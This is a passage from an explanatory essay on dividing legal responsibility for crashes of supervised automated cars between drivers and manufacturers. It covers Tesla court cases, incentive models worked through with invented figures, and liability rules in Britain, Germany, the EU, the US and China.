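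But the finding does not explain why he pressed the pedal. He may have mistaken it for the brake, which would be a less serious fault than accelerating on purpose. The family could also ask whether a car that detects a building ahead should still accelerate when the driver fully presses the pedal.

An override can also be partial. In Key Largo, McGee never pressed the accelerator by more than 20%, and Autopilot continued to steer. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic braking. Investigators therefore can't establish who was driving just from the fact that a driver overrode the automation. They also have to find out which functions the driver took over, which remained active, and whether the car made this clear.

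### Vehicle data and who holds it

Vehicle data was important in all of these cases and often helped both sides. In Benavides, it proved both that McGee had accelerated past the car's speed limit and that Tesla had a record of his misuse. In Katy, it let investigators check the driver's account. Without such records, a driver could blame the automation for any crash, and a manufacturer could blame the driver.

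Vehicle data is limited evidence of a driver's attention. Sensors detected hands on the wheel in both the Gardena and fire-truck crashes, but that does not show where the drivers were looking. The cabin camera in the Tempe crash recorded where the driver was looking. Even a camera cannot record what a driver believed the car would do, and in Benavides the evidence of that belief depended on McGee's testimony.

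The manufacturer, which may also be the defendant, often controls the data or the tools needed to interpret it. The plaintiffs in Benavides accused Tesla of hiding crash data. In its August 2025 motion, Tesla pointed out that Judge Bloom had earlier found no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case. Two months later, according to Electrek, she sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

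The dispute may have affected the verdict. Cummings, a witness for the plaintiffs, told a Bloomberg podcast that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up of data, according to a transcript Tesla attached to its motion. She was not a juror, so this is only her impression. If she is right, part of the $200 million punished what Tesla did after the crash, and that part is weak evidence of how dangerous Autopilot was. Courts can penalise a company for withholding evidence without changing its share of the fault for the crash.

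Data from one car is also not enough to answer some questions. In the example crash, a recorder could show that neither the automation nor the supervisor braked, and a cabin camera could show the phone, but these records could not show that the automation misses one pedestrian in a hundred or that supervisors who watch the road catch 70% of those failures. To estimate those invented rates, a court would need records from thousands of encounters, including those in which nobody was hurt. The pedestrian's family would have to get these records from the manufacturer.

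## Fixing the division in advance through incentives and law

Courts divide responsibility after a crash, when supervisors and manufacturers have already decided how careful to be. A legislature can influence those decisions by announcing in advance who will bear the loss. Economists who study accident law judge a division by how many crashes it prevents and how much the prevention costs.

### Giving both parties a reason to take care

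In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, meaning the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. This works well when one party's precaution is enough to prevent the accident.

*Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973), by the economist John Prather Brown, models accidents in which an injurer and a victim each choose how much care to take. If the injurer always pays in full, the victim has no financial reason to be careful, and if the injurer never pays, the injurer has no such reason. A negligence rule can motivate both. The injurer pays only if they took less care than the law requires, so meeting the standard is cheaper. The victim then expects to bear any remaining loss, and so takes care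 too.

The same reasoning applies to a supervisor and a manufacturer who can each prevent a pedestrian's death. Extending the worked crash to show this requires four more invented figures:

- A hazard like the one in the crash arises once every 50,000 km, which takes 694 hours at 72 km/h.
- Watching the road costs the supervisor $10 an hour in lost leisure or work, or $6,944 per 50,000 km.
- A death counts as a loss of $10 million. This is far more than the 1 million euros of compensation used earlier, because it includes the value of the life itself.
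- The manufacturer can halve the rate of silent failures for $8,000 per 50,000 km.

If the supervisor looks away, the chance of a death at each hazard is 0.8%, so the expected loss is 0.008 × $10 million = $80,000. Watching reduces the expected loss to $30,000. Halving the failure rate halves both figures.

| Who takes care | Expected loss from deaths | Cost of care | Total per 50,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
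| Neither | $80,000 | 0 | $80,000 |
| Manufacturer only | $40,000 | $8,000 | $48,000 |
| Supervisor only | $30,000 | $6,944 | $36,944 |
| Both | $15,000 | $14,944 | $29,944 |

The total is lowest when both take care. Suppose the law makes the supervisor bear a fixed share, s, of every loss, and the manufacturer the rest. With the improved car, watching reduces the expected loss by $40,000 − $15,000 = $25,000. The supervisor gains only s times that amount, so watching is worth the trouble if

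s > 6,944 ÷ 25,000 = 0.28, or 28%

If supervisors watch, improving the car reduces the expected loss by $30,000 − $15,000 = $15,000. The manufacturer gains (1 − s) times that amount, so it improves the car if

s < 1 − 8,000 ÷ 15,000 = 0.47, or 47%

The manufacturer and the supervisor therefore both take care only if the supervisor bears between about 28% and 47% of the loss. If the supervisor's share is smaller, the manufacturer improves the car but the supervisor looks away. If it is larger, the supervisor watches but the manufacturer doesn't improve the car. An equal split is just above this range. Putting the whole loss on the supervisor, who is the cheapest cost avoider here, would cost about $7,000 more per 50,000 km than having both take care.

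The upper limit assumes that buyers cannot tell how safe a car is. A supervisor who bore the whole loss and knew the failure rates would pay $8,000 more for a car that saved $15,000, so the manufacturer would still have a reason to improve it.

A safer car also makes watching less valuable. At the original rate of silent failures, watching reduced the expected loss by $50,000, and a 14% share of the loss was enough to motivate the supervisor. If the manufacturer cut that rate to a tenth, watching would save only $5,000, less than it costs. No share of the loss would then make supervision worthwhile. This is an economic version of the argument that a duty to intervene should be temporary.

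*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) modelled a similar effect between different cars. In its game, a lawmaker chooses how strictly to judge people and automated cars, a manufacturer chooses the quality of its sensors, and human drivers respond. In the main simulation, the manufacturer bought better sensors as automated cars became more common, until those cars made up about 70% of traffic. Human drivers took less care around automated cars than around each other, because they could rely on the automated cars to avoid a collision.

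Di and colleagues then let people's willingness to buy automated cars depend on crash losses. Of the three rules they compared, the one strictest on the manufacturer led to the fewest crashes, but a milder one had the lowest total cost. A legislature therefore has to choose between minimising crashes and minimising total cost. The results depend on cost functions that the researchers chose. The model covers only fully automated cars, because modelling Levels 2 and 3 requires a deeper understanding of how people and automation interact. Dawid, Di and colleagues have since studied safety investment and demand together in *Autonomous vehicles policy and safety investment* (2024).

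### Making only careless supervisors pay

A negligence rule makes supervisors pay only for crashes that happen when they looked away, whereas a fixed share also makes attentive supervisors pay for crashes they could not prevent. With the improved car under a negligence rule, a supervisor who watches spends attention worth $6,944 and pays nothing for crashes, while one who looks away expects to pay up to $40,000. Watching is cheaper as long as careless supervisors bear more than 6,944 ÷ 40,000, or about 17%, of the loss. Their share can be as high as 100%, because when every supervisor watches, the manufacturer bears the whole loss and has a full incentive to improve the car.

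*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule called manufacturer residual liability. If only the operator of a robot is negligent, the operator pays for the whole loss. If neither the operator nor the victim is negligent, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot was defective. The paper argues that the manufacturer should pay in the second case because courts cannot easily judge how much research a company should have done, while a company that pays for the crashes can judge this itself. Such a company also has a reason to update cars it has already sold.

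The Cato Institute, an American think tank, warns that if courts instead judge whether the manufacturer took enough care, they may demand too much safety, or they may accept the industry's usual practice even when further precautions would be worthwhile.

Under residual liability, neither the operator nor the victim pays for crashes that happen despite due care, so operators may use robots too often and victims may encounter them too often. Guerra and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could charge for use. In the worked example, the remaining loss is $15,000 per 50,000 km, so the manufacturer could charge 30 cents per kilometre. In *Robotic Torts*, Guerra, Parisi and colleagues (2024) combine this proposal with their earlier work and conclude that it could drive unsafe technology out of the market.

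The model assumes that supervisors respond to the rule by taking care. If half of the supervisors in the worked example look away anyway, they pay for their own crashes, and the manufacturer pays only for crashes involving the attentive half. Improving the car then saves the manufacturer 0.5 × $15,000 = $7,500, which is less than the $8,000 the improvement costs. But the improvement would reduce the average loss by $27,500, because it helps most when nobody is watching. The manufacturer also has a stronger reason to record inattention than to prevent it, since proof that a supervisor looked away ends its liability.

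Making careless supervisors pay half the loss instead of all of it would solve this problem. They would still expect to pay $20,000 for looking away from the road in the improved car, which is more than attention costs. Improving the car would save the manufacturer $7,500 on crashes with attentive supervisors and $10,000 on crashes with careless ones, so it would do so. Comparative fault can produce a division like this, but only if the manufacturer also pays when the supervisor has done nothing wrong.

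A more radical option is to stop requiring the payments to add up to the loss. Guerra and colleagues discuss the economist Steven Shavell's proposal to make damages payable to the state, but object that victims would then have no reason to sue. A variant could avoid this by making the supervisor and the manufacturer each pay the full loss, one to the family and the other to the state. Both would have a full incentive to take care, but an attentive supervisor could face financial ruin for a crash that nobody could have prevented.

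### When people misjudge the risk

These rules work only if people know what carelessness will cost them. Suppose supervisors think the improved car fails half as often as it does. They expect watching to save $12,500 instead of $25,000, so they will watch only if they bear at least 56% of the loss. But the manufacturer stops improving the car once supervisors bear 47%, so no fixed share makes both take care. The negligence rule still works when errors are larger. Under that rule, a supervisor who looks away would bear the whole loss, so they still watch if they think the car fails a fifth as often as it does, but not if they think it fails a sixth as often.

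Experience will not correct the mistake, because at the original failure rate, someone who drives 15,000 km a year would encounter one silent failure every 333 years.

Most people also cannot pay $10 million. A supervisor with $500,000 to lose and no insurance expects to lose at most 0.004 × $500,000 = $2,000 by looking away, which is less than attention costs. Insurance protects the victim's family but further weakens the incentive to pay attention, unless the insurer can observe attention and charge careless supervisors more. Smaller, more frequent penalties may work better. For example, a car could switch off its automation for a day whenever the supervisor looks away for too long, a penalty people would notice long before a crash.

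The manufacturer can misjudge the risk too, although it has data from many cars. It may also spend too little on safety if courts set damages for a death too low. At $1 million per death, improving the car would save the manufacturer at most $4,000, so it would not spend $8,000 on the improvement even if it paid for every crash.

### When responsibility passes under current law

Legislatures have not adopted percentages like these. Most laws make the person responsible for driving at Level 2 and relieve them of some of that responsibility at Level 3 and above.

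| Rules | When responsibility for the driving leaves the person | What the person still owes |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, Level 2 | Never | Watch the road and intervene |
| Great Britain, authorised self-driving | When the feature starts driving, until the person takes control or the time to take over runs out | Stay awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat, and take over when asked |
| Germany, Level 3 | The person may look away while the automation drives within its limits, but remains the driver | Take over without delay when asked or when circumstances plainly require it |
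| UN Regulation 171, driver assistance | Never | Watch the road and intervene |
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | National law decides | Respond to a request to take over |
| EU product liability | No handover: the manufacturer is liable for defects whoever is driving | Whatever national traffic law requires |
| Florida, Level 3 and above | When the automated system is on, for the purposes of traffic law | Take over when asked, if the car needs a human backup |
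| China, Level 2 | Never | Watch the road and intervene |
| China, Level 3 pilots | The user of the vehicle compensates victims first and may recover the money from others at fault | Take over when asked |

### Great Britain

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is controlling it or monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. This excludes Level 2 vehicles, so the supervisor in the example crash would have the same criminal liability as any other driver.

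If the UK government authorises a car as self-driving, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself. Part 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, protects this person from prosecution for how the car drives. Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually a company, with general responsibility for keeping the car safe and legal.

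The car may issue a "transition demand" for the user-in-charge to take control within a set time. The demand must be noticeable and give the person enough time to prepare, and the car must keep driving safely until the time runs out. The user-in-charge normally loses immunity only at the end of this period. If they have not taken over by then, the car must still deal safely with the situation, and they remain immune from prosecution for an offence that results from its failure to do so.

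The immunity can also cover events just after a handover. If the car creates a danger and the person takes control too late for a careful and competent driver to avoid the offence, the person is not guilty. The immunity does not protect someone who deliberately tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it is not authorised to. A user-in-charge who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had run out, so they will depend on the car's records.

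*Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a government call for evidence from December 2025, explains that a user-in-charge may take their eyes off the road and use a built-in screen, but not a mobile phone. If the car in the worked crash had been an authorised self-driving car that issued no demand to take over, the supervisor could be punished for using the phone but not for the death. In the variant, the supervisor would lose immunity for their own driving once they grabbed the wheel, because a user-in-charge is by definition not controlling the car.

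A separate law, the UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, covers compensation. When an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim. It can then try to recover the money from a manufacturer or another driver who is legally responsible. If the insurer cannot establish that anyone else is legally responsible, it bears the loss, whereas under manufacturer residual liability the manufacturer would. The insurer then passes the loss on to car owners through premiums.

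The new system is not yet fully in operation. The government cannot authorise any car until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and it was consulting on a draft until 9 September 2026 (*Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026). The draft requires automated cars to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It leaves handovers to later rules (UK government, *Automated vehicles*, 2026).

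### Germany and the UN rules

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers take their attention off the road while a Level 3 system drives. The person who switches the system on is still legally the driver and must stay alert enough to take over without delay, either when the system prompts them or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer handle the driving. A driver who ignores a burst tyre cannot use the lack of a warning as an excuse, but someone using the system properly could hardly be at fault for not noticing a pedestrian it had failed to detect.

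The car's owner is liable to the victim even if they were not at fault, up to a total of 10 million euros for deaths and injuries caused by automated driving. The driver is also liable unless they show that they were not at fault, and the manufacturer may be liable for a defect. According to *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), the law firm Dentons considers this a balanced model for other countries. The car must record when control changes hands and when it asks the driver to take over. These records help establish what duties the driver had at the time.

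UN vehicle regulations set technical conditions for approving cars in the countries that apply them, but do not determine who pays for a crash. Regulation 171 covers assistance systems that the driver must supervise. It requires the car to check whether the driver is attentive and issue warnings if not. Tesla has renamed its Full Self-Driving system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, and a new version of the regulation could help it win approval there, according to *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026). The new name gives supervisors a more accurate idea of their role.

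Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a form of Level 3. According to the British call for evidence, the car must give the person at least 10 seconds to take over, and must bring itself to a safe stop if they do not. At 20 m/s, a car travels 200 m in 10 seconds, but the pedestrian in the worked crash becomes visible only 100 m ahead. A transition demand therefore cannot transfer responsibility for such a hazard in time, so the automation has to deal with sudden hazards itself.

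A draft UN regulation on automated driving sets no minimum time and would let manufacturers justify their own. The British government said in June 2026 that it expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it. Removing the minimum would let manufacturers adapt the time to the situation, but they would also have an interest in choosing a short one.

### The EU product liability directive

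A new EU directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise later through software updates under their control.

The directive makes it easier for victims to obtain and use evidence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, if the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

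The directive also bars a manufacturer from paying a victim less because a third party contributed to the harm. If the car in the example crash was defective, the pedestrian's family could claim the full loss from the manufacturer, even though the supervisor was looking at a phone. National law would determine how much the manufacturer could recover from the supervisor. Under Florida's several liability rule, the family could generally claim only the manufacturer's percentage share of the loss.

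Whether missing one pedestrian in a hundred is a defect is debatable. The manufacturer could argue that it tells drivers of a Level 2 car to watch the road, but courts must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the car. The directive does not cover claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make such claims easier but withdrew it in 2025, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

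### The United States and China

In the United States, federal law regulates vehicle safety, while states license drivers and set most liability rules. Mondaq described this as a patchwork in 2025, when a Senate committee was considering a bill on automated vehicles. Meeting federal standards generally does not protect a manufacturer from a claim under state law.

Florida law treats an automated driving system as the operator while it is on, but only if it can perform the whole driving task. A Level 2 system does not qualify, so the driver remains the operator. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Such laws show who is responsible for a traffic violation, but not how a civil jury should divide a loss.

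China also treats the person in a Level 2 car as the driver. In September 2025, regulators published a draft mandatory standard for such cars, including requirements to check that drivers are paying attention. In December 2025, they approved two Level 3 models for trials on specified roads. Under national rules for these trials, the organisation using the vehicle compensates victims for the vehicle's share of a loss and can then recover money from a manufacturer or developer that was at fault.

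Shenzhen has had its own rules since 2022. If a car has a driver, the driver pays for the car's share of the loss, even when the automation was driving. If a fully automated car has no driver, its owner or manager pays. Whoever pays can then claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. These rules give victims someone to claim against but can leave an individual to pursue the manufacturer.

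### Supervising from a distance

Some automated cars have no supervisor on board, but a person in a control room can help when needed. That person's responsibility depends on what they do. A remote driver steers and brakes, and so has similar duties to a driver in the car. A remote assistant might identify an object or suggest a path while the automated system controls the car. The British call for evidence says that this assistance should not be safety-critical and that the automated system should keep final responsibility for the driving.

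The UK Act lets the government license companies to oversee journeys without a user-in-charge. These companies would be responsible for detecting and responding to problems. Using a car with neither a person in a position to control it nor licensed oversight would be an offence, punishable by up to life imprisonment if it caused a death. Germany requires driverless cars to have a "technical supervisor", who can approve a manoeuvre the car proposes or switch off the automation, but does not have to watch the road continuously.

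A remote assistant would be a poor safeguard against the silent failure in the example crash. If sending the video and the braking command together took half a second, the time to respond would fall from 3.75 to 3.25 seconds. The assistant might also be dealing with another car. Blaming the assistant alone would create another moral crumple zone. The company decides how many cars each assistant handles, so making it bear the loss gives it a reason to employ enough assistants.

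### Manufacturers that promise to pay

A manufacturer can also accept liability voluntarily. In 2015, Volvo promised to accept full liability for its cars in autonomous mode, and Mercedes later did the same for Drive Pilot. In July 2025, the Chinese carmaker BYD promised customers in China that it would cover losses caused by its automated parking.

Buyers can learn something about a car's safety from these promises, because they cost the manufacturer much less if the car is reliable. If nobody watches the road, a promise to pay for every death in the worked example costs the manufacturer $80,000 per 50,000 km. If the automation failed in one encounter in 100,000 instead of one in 100, the promise would cost $80. But a manufacturer can also keep the cost down by limiting where the promise applies, so buyers need to read the conditions.

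A manufacturer's unconditional promise to cover losses would be harmful at Level 2 because the supervisor would have no financial reason to watch. In the worked example, this raises the total cost from $29,944 to $48,000. A promise to pay only when the supervisor was watching would preserve the incentive and protect attentive supervisors from paying for failures they could not catch. At Level 3, where nobody has to watch, the manufacturer can promise more.

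A promise to the buyer may not give the pedestrian's family a right to claim from the manufacturer, and only the law can protect the supervisor from prosecution.
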